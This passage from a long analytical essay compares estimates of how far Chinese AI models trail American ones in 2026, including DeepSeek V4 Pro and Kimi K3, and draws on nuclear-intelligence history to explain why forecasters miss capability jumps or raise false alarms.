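| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point of it on a fifth. It was 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI kept PortBench's questions private and used a non-public set for ARC-AGI-2, so developers had little chance to train on either.

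To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI weights the five subjects equally, so the three mathematics contests together count as much as ARC-AGI-2 alone. This weighting widens V4 Pro's gap behind Opus 4.6 from about 5 points, in a plain average of the nine benchmarks, to nearly 8.

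On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI is an American agency and might prefer to find a large American lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that its chart shows the gap widening, while the gap looks steady on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

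*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that partly support CAISI's findings. V4 Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as an American model five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new. Both governments therefore found V4 Pro to be more than two months behind, though the British tests cover only hacking.

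DeepSeek was describing a finished model, not making a forecast, so its V4 Pro announcement was not strictly a false alarm. But anyone who accepted the company's figures and concluded that China was two months behind would have been falsely alarmed. Someone who ignored the announcement and assumed the usual seven-month lag would have come within a month of CAISI's estimate.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, was already known when it released Kimi K3. In November 2025 CAISI had judged its K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, attracted attention in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks without help. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), people agreed that China was catching up and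 disagreed mainly about how quickly. Also in June, David Sacks, a former White House AI official, put the American lead at six to nine months.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone and noted that leaders had taken comfort in estimates that it was six to 12 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the US industry was taken by surprise. Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

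K3 did well in some independent comparisons. It ranked first in the evaluation company Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself reported that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objected that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work and none tested hacking, very long texts or serious mathematics.

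K3 did much worse on tests that Moonshot had left out. On FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. The testers called these results preliminary, and K3's overall rating rests on one benchmark. The Decoder thought the results fit the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI had already measured for other Chinese models.

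The analyst also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, which is not Epoch AI's official figure. People who guessed the score before the calculation expected 156 to 159, so by then they were slightly overestimating K3. This score puts K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. K3 was about seven months behind if its true score is at the bottom of the interval, and less than three months behind if it is at the top.

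Whether Sacks was wrong therefore depends on which index is used. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, far less than the six to nine months he estimated. On the ECI, the central estimate is just outside his range, but its uncertainty interval extends well into that range. Sacks was also estimating the lead as of June, not predicting it for July, and he gave no probability. So although K3 surprised people, no recorded forecast clearly failed.

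Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, made something like a forecast when he wrote on social media that further results were likely to keep K3 "at the top of the pack". Third place on a general index might fit that description, but the results on mathematics and hacking would not. Another analyst, Patrick Moorhead, compared the response to K3 with the response to R1 and called it an overreaction.

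By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, because many models score within a few points of each other. In August K3 had 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol had 61 and Anthropic's Opus 5 had 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The gap looked much wider in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so some of the increase from three points to 18 comes from the new method. Still, the claim that the American lead had disappeared no longer held up by the end of autumn. Cloutier and her colleagues, who had been dismissive of R1, did consider K3 capable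 of much of the coding work that earns Anthropic its revenue.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models between one and nine months behind. Epoch AI (2026) gives a separate figure comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with US models, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
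| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with US models, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models since January 2026, on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with US models since 2023, on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Chinese with US models, on five subjects | about 8 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese with US models, from several sources | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI), 3 to 6 (Mozilla), up to 9 at most |

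Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice, with many companies buying training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Tests that include private questions, such as CAISI's, tend to show a larger lag. By scaling01's count, the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, where Chinese companies have improved quickly. The index may still be a good guide to everyday usefulness.

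The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025 that scored 145.3 on the ECI. This score passed that of the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so China was four months behind. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's table clearly improved on Qwen3's score in the rest of the year. At the end of December, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the most recent leading American model that China had passed, so the lag had grown to nine months. Someone who measures the gap only when a Chinese company releases a strong model will nearly always find it small.

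A lag can also be measured backwards or forwards. The backward lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, which is about five months for K3. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The trend line from scaling01 has Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs the forward lag, which depends on a forecast.

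The same gap can look different in points and in months. Epoch AI puts open models four months behind the frontier, or 8 points on the ECI, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. The frontier advances in steps, so a follower can match a model released four months ago and still be more than four months of typical progress behind the current frontier.

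Percentages are even harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May, then to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Those 2.3 points could represent a few weeks of work or many months, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Stanford's statement that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

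For general capability, the estimates of four to nine months seem the most believable because they come from broader tests or from questions that developers had not seen. The gap has probably narrowed in hacking, where UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute warned that this measurement did not show whether open models would repeat the large gains American companies made in April 2026.

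### Surprises between American developers

OpenAI's o1 passes the part of the test that K3 and V4 Pro struggled with, because its advantage was real and the faster pace that began around then continued. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on the ECI three and a half months later. The case still lacks a dated forecast that o1 proved wrong.

Its successor, o3, did produce a recorded miss. People who answered AI Digest's survey before o3 was announced had forecast the best FrontierMath score by any developer at the end of 2025, and o3's score already beat their median forecast. They misjudged the timing, but the survey doesn't show which company they expected to reach that score.

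Claude Mythos Preview also exceeded a projection. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections, and the institute counted their gains among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

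This counts as a miss if the institute's projection was its middle estimate, but it is a weak one, because the institute gave no probability for a jump of this size. The jump was also smaller outside hacking. By scaling01's conversion, Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, roughly three points above the previous best, while the median gain for a new record is two points. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was not far behind. It released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since February.

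The steepest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded a best score of 0.5% at its launch in March. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores use the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which included features designed by OpenAI. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37.2 points, more than the 32.7 points separating it from Opus 5 on the standard harness.

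Nobody could have expressed the size of this jump as a number of months of earlier progress, because a best score of 0.5% gives almost no trend to extend. A forecaster in March could reasonably have expected anything from a few percent to near-complete success by the autumn. Nobody can call the result a miss without knowing what someone had predicted.

### Forecasts about who will lead

A change of leader is too common to be surprising in itself. Epoch AI found that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The count seems to include changes between models from the same company, since OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini. The median implies a base rate of about 50% for today's top model still leading in seven weeks. If the chance of losing the lead were the same every week, the chance of still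 leading after six months would be about 8%.

That base rate applies to American developers. Epoch AI lists no Chinese model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, but Stanford's researchers say the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Forecasters predicting a Chinese lead need to name the ranking they mean.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* records a prediction that a Chinese company would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, and gives Artificial Analysis and Arena's ranking as examples of such leaderboards. K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding ranking but third on Artificial Analysis's index, so it fulfilled the prediction if a ranking for one kind of task counts, but not if only an overall ranking does.

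Forecasts by scaling01 name a developer and a date, which makes them easier to score. In the first, Moonshot's trend on the ECI reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score on 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. In the second, Moonshot's trend on Artificial Analysis's index overtakes Anthropic's in February 2027. The second forecast looks doubtful because Moonshot was 18 points behind in the November scores, and scaling01 had never trusted that index as a measure of general capability.

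Prediction markets on which company will have the best model on a given date give each developer a probability, which neither Sacks nor CAISI did. Their prices would still be an incomplete guide to surprises like these. R1 never led the ECI, and K3 only came third on Artificial Analysis's index, so traders who gave DeepSeek or Moonshot almost no chance of first place on those rankings would have been right, even if they had badly misjudged how far behind either company was. A question such as "Will Moonshot release a model by 31 July that scores at least 155 on the ECI?" would have tested that judgment directly.

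### The verdict on each case

| Case | Forecast or estimate beforehand | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | US lead of three years or more, estimated in 2022 | One to four months behind on the ECI | Surprise without a recorded miss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's claim to be near the frontier | About eight months behind on CAISI's tests, five or more on British hacking tests | False alarm for anyone who believed the claim |
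| Kimi K3, July 2026 | US lead of six to nine months | One to five months behind, depending on the index | Surprise without a recorded miss |
| OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | No dated forecast | A real jump, which Google overtook within four months | Surprise without a recorded miss |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | Median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, made before the announcement | o3's reported score passed that forecast a year early | Miss |
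| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK projections of hacking ability | Above the projections, as was GPT-5.5 | Weak miss, with no stated probability |
| ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026 | No dated forecast | Best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% | Surprise without a recorded miss |

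## Finding why a jump was missed

Only two of the seven AI cases above count as misses, which is too few to show which causes are common. Nuclear intelligence and surveys of how officials judge probabilities provide more evidence. The cause matters because a forecaster who never had the relevant information needs different help from one who had it and gave it too little weight. Hindsight makes it easy to find a plausible cause for any miss. A reviewer should therefore look for a specific sign of each possible cause and check whether the same sign was present when forecasts proved right.

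### Capabilities that outsiders could not yet see

A forecaster can misjudge a rival because the rival has not released its best model. Developers seldom publish the date a model first worked, but several have revealed enough to measure part of the delay before release.

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and published its account of the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He did not say which of its two versions he meant, so the range in the table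 is wide.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's pre-release work | Release, March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Announcement, April 2026 | 42 days |
| Kimi K3 | Announcement and hosted access, July 2026 | Publication of the weights | 11 days |

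These intervals start and end at different events, so averaging them would mean little. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a particular user can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download the weights may never be able to run it. The lag also depends on where the observer is. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies, notes that the companies sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all.

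A published ranking can therefore be out of date on the day it appears. Epoch AI's recent trend is about 14 ECI points a year, so a six-week lag amounts to 1.6 points and a six-month lag to 7. The median new record beats the old one by only 2 points. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the public heard of it, and the median leader keeps first place for only about seven. When a model reaches the top of the ranking, another company may already be using a better one. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that its estimate is probably too low whenever the leading companies are holding back stronger models.

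Forecasters who test only a released version can also miss what the developer has. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the public one, blocks requests in some high-risk fields, so tests of it may understate what Anthropic can do in those fields.

An unreleased model may also speed up work on its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' internal use of AI shapes the pace of later public releases in ways outsiders cannot examine. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff reported a fourfold average increase in productivity from Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the model's above-trend gains came from sources other than AI speeding up its research, but it was less confident of this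 than it had been for any earlier model.

It is unclear whether release lags are growing. In early 2025, at least one observer thought they had been steady or shrinking. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views*, 50% expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only 20% expected a public release. Some also mentioned pressures against secrecy, such as the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting. Even a constant lag could hide more progress if development sped up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes this point about company insiders, whose two-month head start would cover far more progress if development were very fast.

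A document showing that the rival was using a model internally before the forecast's deadline is evidence of this cause. A reviewer who finds one should score the forecast twice, once against the capabilities the rival had by the deadline and once against those it had released.

Concealment also causes false alarms when observers assume that a secretive rival must be hiding something. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Iraq was deliberately unclear about its weapons before 2003 to deter Iran, and this probably influenced the American overestimate. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has non-public models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. Unseen models are a reason to widen the range of estimates, but they don't show that a particular rival is ahead.

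### Estimates based on chips and uranium

When analysts cannot test a rival's capability directly, they often infer it from the rival's supply of a necessary input. For a bomb this was uranium or plutonium, and for AI it is usually chips. The method fails if the rival has more of the input than analysts know, gets more from each unit, or finds a way to use less.

These errors multiply. Suppose an analyst believes a developer has 10,000 chips and gets as much from each as its competitors do, but the developer has secretly bought another 5,000 and gets 60% more work from each chip. It then has 2.4 times as much useful computing power as the analyst thinks. If learning from other companies' models also halves the computing work it needs, the analyst's estimate of its effective computing power is too low by a factor of 4.8, even though none of the three errors alone exceeds a factor of two.

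All three are plausible in AI. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips, the Cipher Brief reports. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. A follower can catch up without repeating all the leader's research, so the leader's costs are a poor guide to how long catching up will take.

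Analysts can also know about an input and wrongly rule it out. Before India's nuclear test in 1974, American, British and West German intelligence knew about the plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, but assumed India would not use it because India had accepted limits on the use of such equipment. They misjudged what India believed it was allowed to do, even though India had said openly that it did not think an underground "peaceful" explosion would break its agreements.

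A reviewer should check whether forecasters trusted an estimate of inputs over more direct evidence. The CIA's analysts did this when they set aside the evidence of the calcium shipments. Forecasters tracking an AI developer would do the same if they dismissed a strong independent test result because they believed the company could not have enough chips.

The same inference can produce false alarms. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Iraq was using them for ordinary rockets. A developer that buys many chips may need them to serve its customers, not to train a better model. Days after India's nuclear test, West German intelligence erred in both directions. It probably underestimated India's plutonium, but it also reported plans for uranium enrichment a decade before India built even a pilot plant.

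### A score that leaps while ability rises steadily

Some tasks give no credit for partial success. If a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. The table shows what happens if *p* rises by five percentage points each quarter.

| Quarter | Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Gain on the whole task |
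|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.8% | – |
| 2 | 75% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 80% | 10.7% | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 85% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 15.2 points |
| 6 | 95% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

A forecaster in the third quarter who saw only the whole-task scores and expected the latest gain to repeat each quarter would predict 26% for the sixth quarter. The actual score is 60%. A forecaster who took the tenth root of each score would see a steady rise from 70% to 80% and, by extending it, predict the 60% correctly.

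In real tasks, a model may notice a failed step and try again. A single retry at each step would raise success on the whole task in the first quarter from 3% to 39%, so a change in the software around a model can raise its score sharply without any change in the model itself. Calling the underlying rise steady is also partly a choice, because going from 70% to 75% removes a sixth of the failures on each step, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

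Scores for parts of a task help a reviewer tell whether the scoring caused an apparent jump. For example, UK AISI's simulated network attack counts the steps a model completes, which can reveal progress long before any model finishes the attack. If the step counts had been rising steadily, forecasters were tracking the wrong score. If the step counts jumped too, the scoring was probably not the cause.

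The leap can also make observers overestimate how fast a rival is improving. Someone who sees a score rise from 35% to 60% in a quarter may conclude that the rival has found a new method and is speeding up, although its success rate on each step rose by the same five points as before. The leap matters to users, because a model that finishes most of its jobs is much more useful than one that fails most of them, but it is weak evidence that later progress will be faster.

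A forecaster can also rely on a sound indicator that measures a different ability from the one that matters. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on the ECI, a general capability index. But its *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking, and open models about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. If a government worried about hacking had relied on the general index, it would have overestimated its rivals by two or three months.

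Similarly, Western analysts focused so much on China's nuclear programme, which they expected to drive India's decisions, that they were less alert to India's own preparations for a nuclear test.

### Overconfidence and old estimates

Even with good information, forecasters may give too little probability to an outcome they consider unlikely. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, measured this tendency in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners attending four military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

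They were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

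The figure for the 10% statements is the most worrying one for forecasts of a rival's progress. If forecasters judged capability jumps in the same way, events they gave one chance in ten would happen about one time in three, and many misses would be strong ones. But that figure should not be applied directly to real estimates, which involve research and discussion, because the officials answered quickly and mostly about facts. They were even more overconfident on the forecasting questions, though those may have been harder. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were systematically underconfident.

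The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Friedman tested this by asking half of them a question and the other half its opposite, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%. The wording of a question may therefore affect which error people make. For example, two groups with the same evidence could be asked opposite questions, and one could give a 55% chance that a rival will take the lead by June while the other gives a 55% chance that it will not. The first group raises a false alarm if the rival fails, and the second misses the change if it succeeds.

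Friedman also gave some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Officials who read it averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. A score of 0.274 is still worse than always answering 50%. Greater caution can also make a miss less severe without preventing it. Moving a 10% estimate to 40% turns a strong miss into an ordinary one, but only better information or reasoning would have taken the estimate above 50%.

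To recognise overconfidence behind a miss, a reviewer has to collect the forecaster's other 10% estimates and see how many came true.

Anchoring, or staying too close to an earlier figure, is easier to detect. The CIA was still giving mid-1953 as the date for a Soviet bomb after the Soviet Union had tested one. An unchanged estimate can be correct, so it suggests anchoring only if it stayed the same as relevant new evidence arrived. In AI, the earlier figure may already be out of date when forecasters receive it, as was the Cybench score that AI Digest gave its respondents.

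Anchoring on a recent shock leads to false alarms rather than missed jumps. After India's 1974 nuclear test, analysts expected India to build weapons sooner than it did. Bollfrass attributes this partly to analysts extrapolating in a straight line from the test and partly to their compensating for having missed it.

Analysts may also assume that a rival thinks as they do. Bollfrass suggests that Americans explained other countries' nuclear decisions by military competition because they were competing militarily with the Soviet Union themselves. This made them too sure that India would act only in response to China or Pakistan. Similarly, an AI company that assumes its competitors need the same methods it uses could overestimate one that lacks its resources, or overlook one that has found a cheaper method. A reviewer can check whether the estimate rests on facts about the rival or only on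 what the forecaster's own organisation would have done.

### Warnings that went nowhere

Someone in an organisation may foresee a jump without affecting its official forecast. After the Indian test, an American review found that a few reports had pointed to India's intentions, but analysts had paid them little attention and collectors had not followed them up properly. Collectors had also assumed finding hard evidence was mainly someone else's job. British intelligence had considered that India might get around the limits on its Canadian reactors, but removed this judgement before sharing its assessment with allied services, possibly because Canada was one of them.

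Forecasters often get little reward for being accurate. Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that American military promotion rules once penalised intelligence officers, so capable officers avoided intelligence work. West German intelligence reported on India in detail but offered little analysis, which, as Bollfrass observes, gave it few opportunities to be wrong. Friedman adds that most security organisations do not systematically collect the data that would show officials how accurate they are.

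Forecasters can also build a good reputation by never predicting a rare event. Betts repeats a story about a British official who worked at the Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He supposedly said he was "only wrong twice". If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time despite missing both world wars.

Warning too early can make later warnings less credible. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did that October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with his colleagues and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. In this case a false alarm helped cause a miss, so treating the two as separate problems would leave out part of the explanation.

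Drafts, dissents and internal messages dated before the event are the best evidence of this cause. A reviewer should also count the dissents that proved wrong, because someone in a large organisation will nearly always have predicted what happened. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out that policymakers often ignore predictions, so more accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

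### Whether some failures are inevitable

Betts argues that reorganising intelligence cannot prevent major failures, because people can reasonably read ambiguous evidence in different ways and reforms become less effective over time. He also thinks the worst failures come less from analysts who overlooked evidence than from leaders who heard a correct estimate and dismissed it. Common remedies, such as planning for the worst case or appointing someone to argue against the majority, either are impractical for busy leaders or create new problems.

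Two cases in his notes show that a rule to trust finished analysis over raw reports would have helped in one crisis and done harm in another. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the attack on Israel in 1973, officials set aside raw warning signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely.

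In Miller's data, American analysts learned from their early errors mainly to raise fewer false alarms, and the share of events they missed hardly changed. His evidence of learning is still the strongest argument against a pessimistic reading of Betts, but it gives little reason to think that learning reduced misses.

The two findings are compatible. Betts claims that some failures will always occur, not that their number is fixed. He was mostly concerned with events such as surprise attacks, which the attacker hides. Miller's analysts judged whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, often over about ten years, and had time to correct themselves. AI forecasting seems to lie between these two cases. Developers keep secrets, but new models arrive every few weeks, so forecasters get much more frequent feedback than either group had.

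### What made nuclear programmes hard to judge

The causes discussed so far mostly concern the forecaster. Bollfrass also asked which features of a nuclear programme made it harder to assess, and summarised the results for Good Authority. These features are a useful checklist for AI, although his summary gives no figures for the size of each effect, and the features may partly reflect other differences between countries.

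| Finding about nuclear programmes | Does the condition hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Analysts did worse on large and complex programmes | Yes for the biggest companies, which use computing power for customers, research and training |
| Analysts did worse on programmes that relied on imports | Yes for developers that depend on foreign chips or learn from foreign models |
| Stricter international inspections improved estimates | Mostly no, though some developers let outside groups test their models |
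| Formal commitments gave analysts useful information | Only partly, since reporting rules are new and often vague |

The finding about imports is surprising, because foreign sales leave records. British and American intelligence watched the early career of A. Q. Khan, who ran an illegal nuclear supply network, yet still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Suppliers may know more than other observers. West Germany, for example, had weaker intelligence services than Britain or the United States, but its nuclear trade gave it detailed knowledge of Argentina's capabilities. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing to AI developers could have similar knowledge of their customers.

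Inspections helped even when inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder. AI has no equivalent inspections. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that neither this law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies must disclose about the models involved. They propose that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days. Only regulators and trusted outside groups would receive the more sensitive details, so a rival would learn little.

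AI developers are easier to judge than countries with nuclear programs. They usually sell access to their models, so anyone can test a released one, whereas countries did not let their enemies examine their bombs. AI developers' aims are also clearer, because the leading companies clearly want more capable models. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described a country's current nuclear capabilities correctly but had much more trouble with its intentions.

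A refusal to accept outside checks is harder to interpret. Argentina resisted inspections and treaties largely out of a nationalist desire for independence, and its resistance led American analysts to overestimate its interest in nuclear explosives during the 1970s. An AI company that turns away outside testers might be hiding a stronger model, protecting its methods, or keeping a weak result from being published.

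## Correcting the record for selection bias

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, a September 2024 article for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Tel Aviv University professor Azar Gat claims that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, found that British and American estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time. Gat's claim makes forecasters look far worse than Bollfrass's finding does, but both could be true.

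Gat measures the share of attacks that caught the victim unprepared, while Bollfrass measures the share of estimates that were correct. A story in Gat's article shows how much these rates can differ. Eli Zeira, who ran Israeli military intelligence in 1973, imagined a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace. If the blue parrot does this for ten years and there is one attack, it is wrong in only one of about 3,650 forecasts but has missed every attack.

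The difference in what Gat and Miller count doesn't fully explain the gap between their miss rates. If we count by event, as Gat does, Miller's nuclear data still give a miss rate of 23%, far below 100%. An attacker picks the day and gains from the victim's ignorance, while Miller's analysts usually had a ten-year window. An AI company may keep a new model secret, but the model works just as well if rivals expect it, so in this respect capability jumps are probably more like nuclear programmes than surprise attacks.

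### Gat's thirteen attacks

Gat lists 13 cases, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and says they include every attempt at strategic surprise, which he defines as surprise at the very beginning of a war. One case doesn't fit this definition, because China entered the Korean War some months after it started. The list may also be incomplete. It includes the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 but not the 1956 invasion of Hungary, which Smith admits no National Intelligence Estimate had forecast. Adding Hungary would support Gat, but if he missed one successful surprise, he could also have missed a failed one.

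The attack on Israel in October 1973 was only partly a surprise. The night before, Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of the Egyptian president who was spying for Israel, warned that war was coming, and Israel began mobilising the next morning. It had already raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because of the Syrian build-up. A scorer would record a miss for Israel's assessment from a week earlier but might well record a hit for its assessment that morning. Barnea (2025) disputed Gat's conclusions in *Strategic Surprise*, and Gat replied at the end of the same article. He repeated that every attempt had succeeded, but added that warning is a matter of degree and that the Golan would have fallen without Israel's preparations.

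Even 12 successes out of 12 would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a true success rate of 78% would still produce that result about one time in 20.

Cancelled attacks are a more serious problem. An attacker who sees that the other side is ready can wait. Gat replies that it is still astonishing that every decision to go ahead led to success, but that doesn't really answer the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers prepare 30 surprise attacks and call off the 18 that defenders notice. If the other 12 succeed, the record contains only successes, even though defenders detected 60% of the preparations. Gat is more convincing when he says that historians would know about a failed attack that had started a war. They would be much less likely to know about one that a government had planned and quietly dropped.

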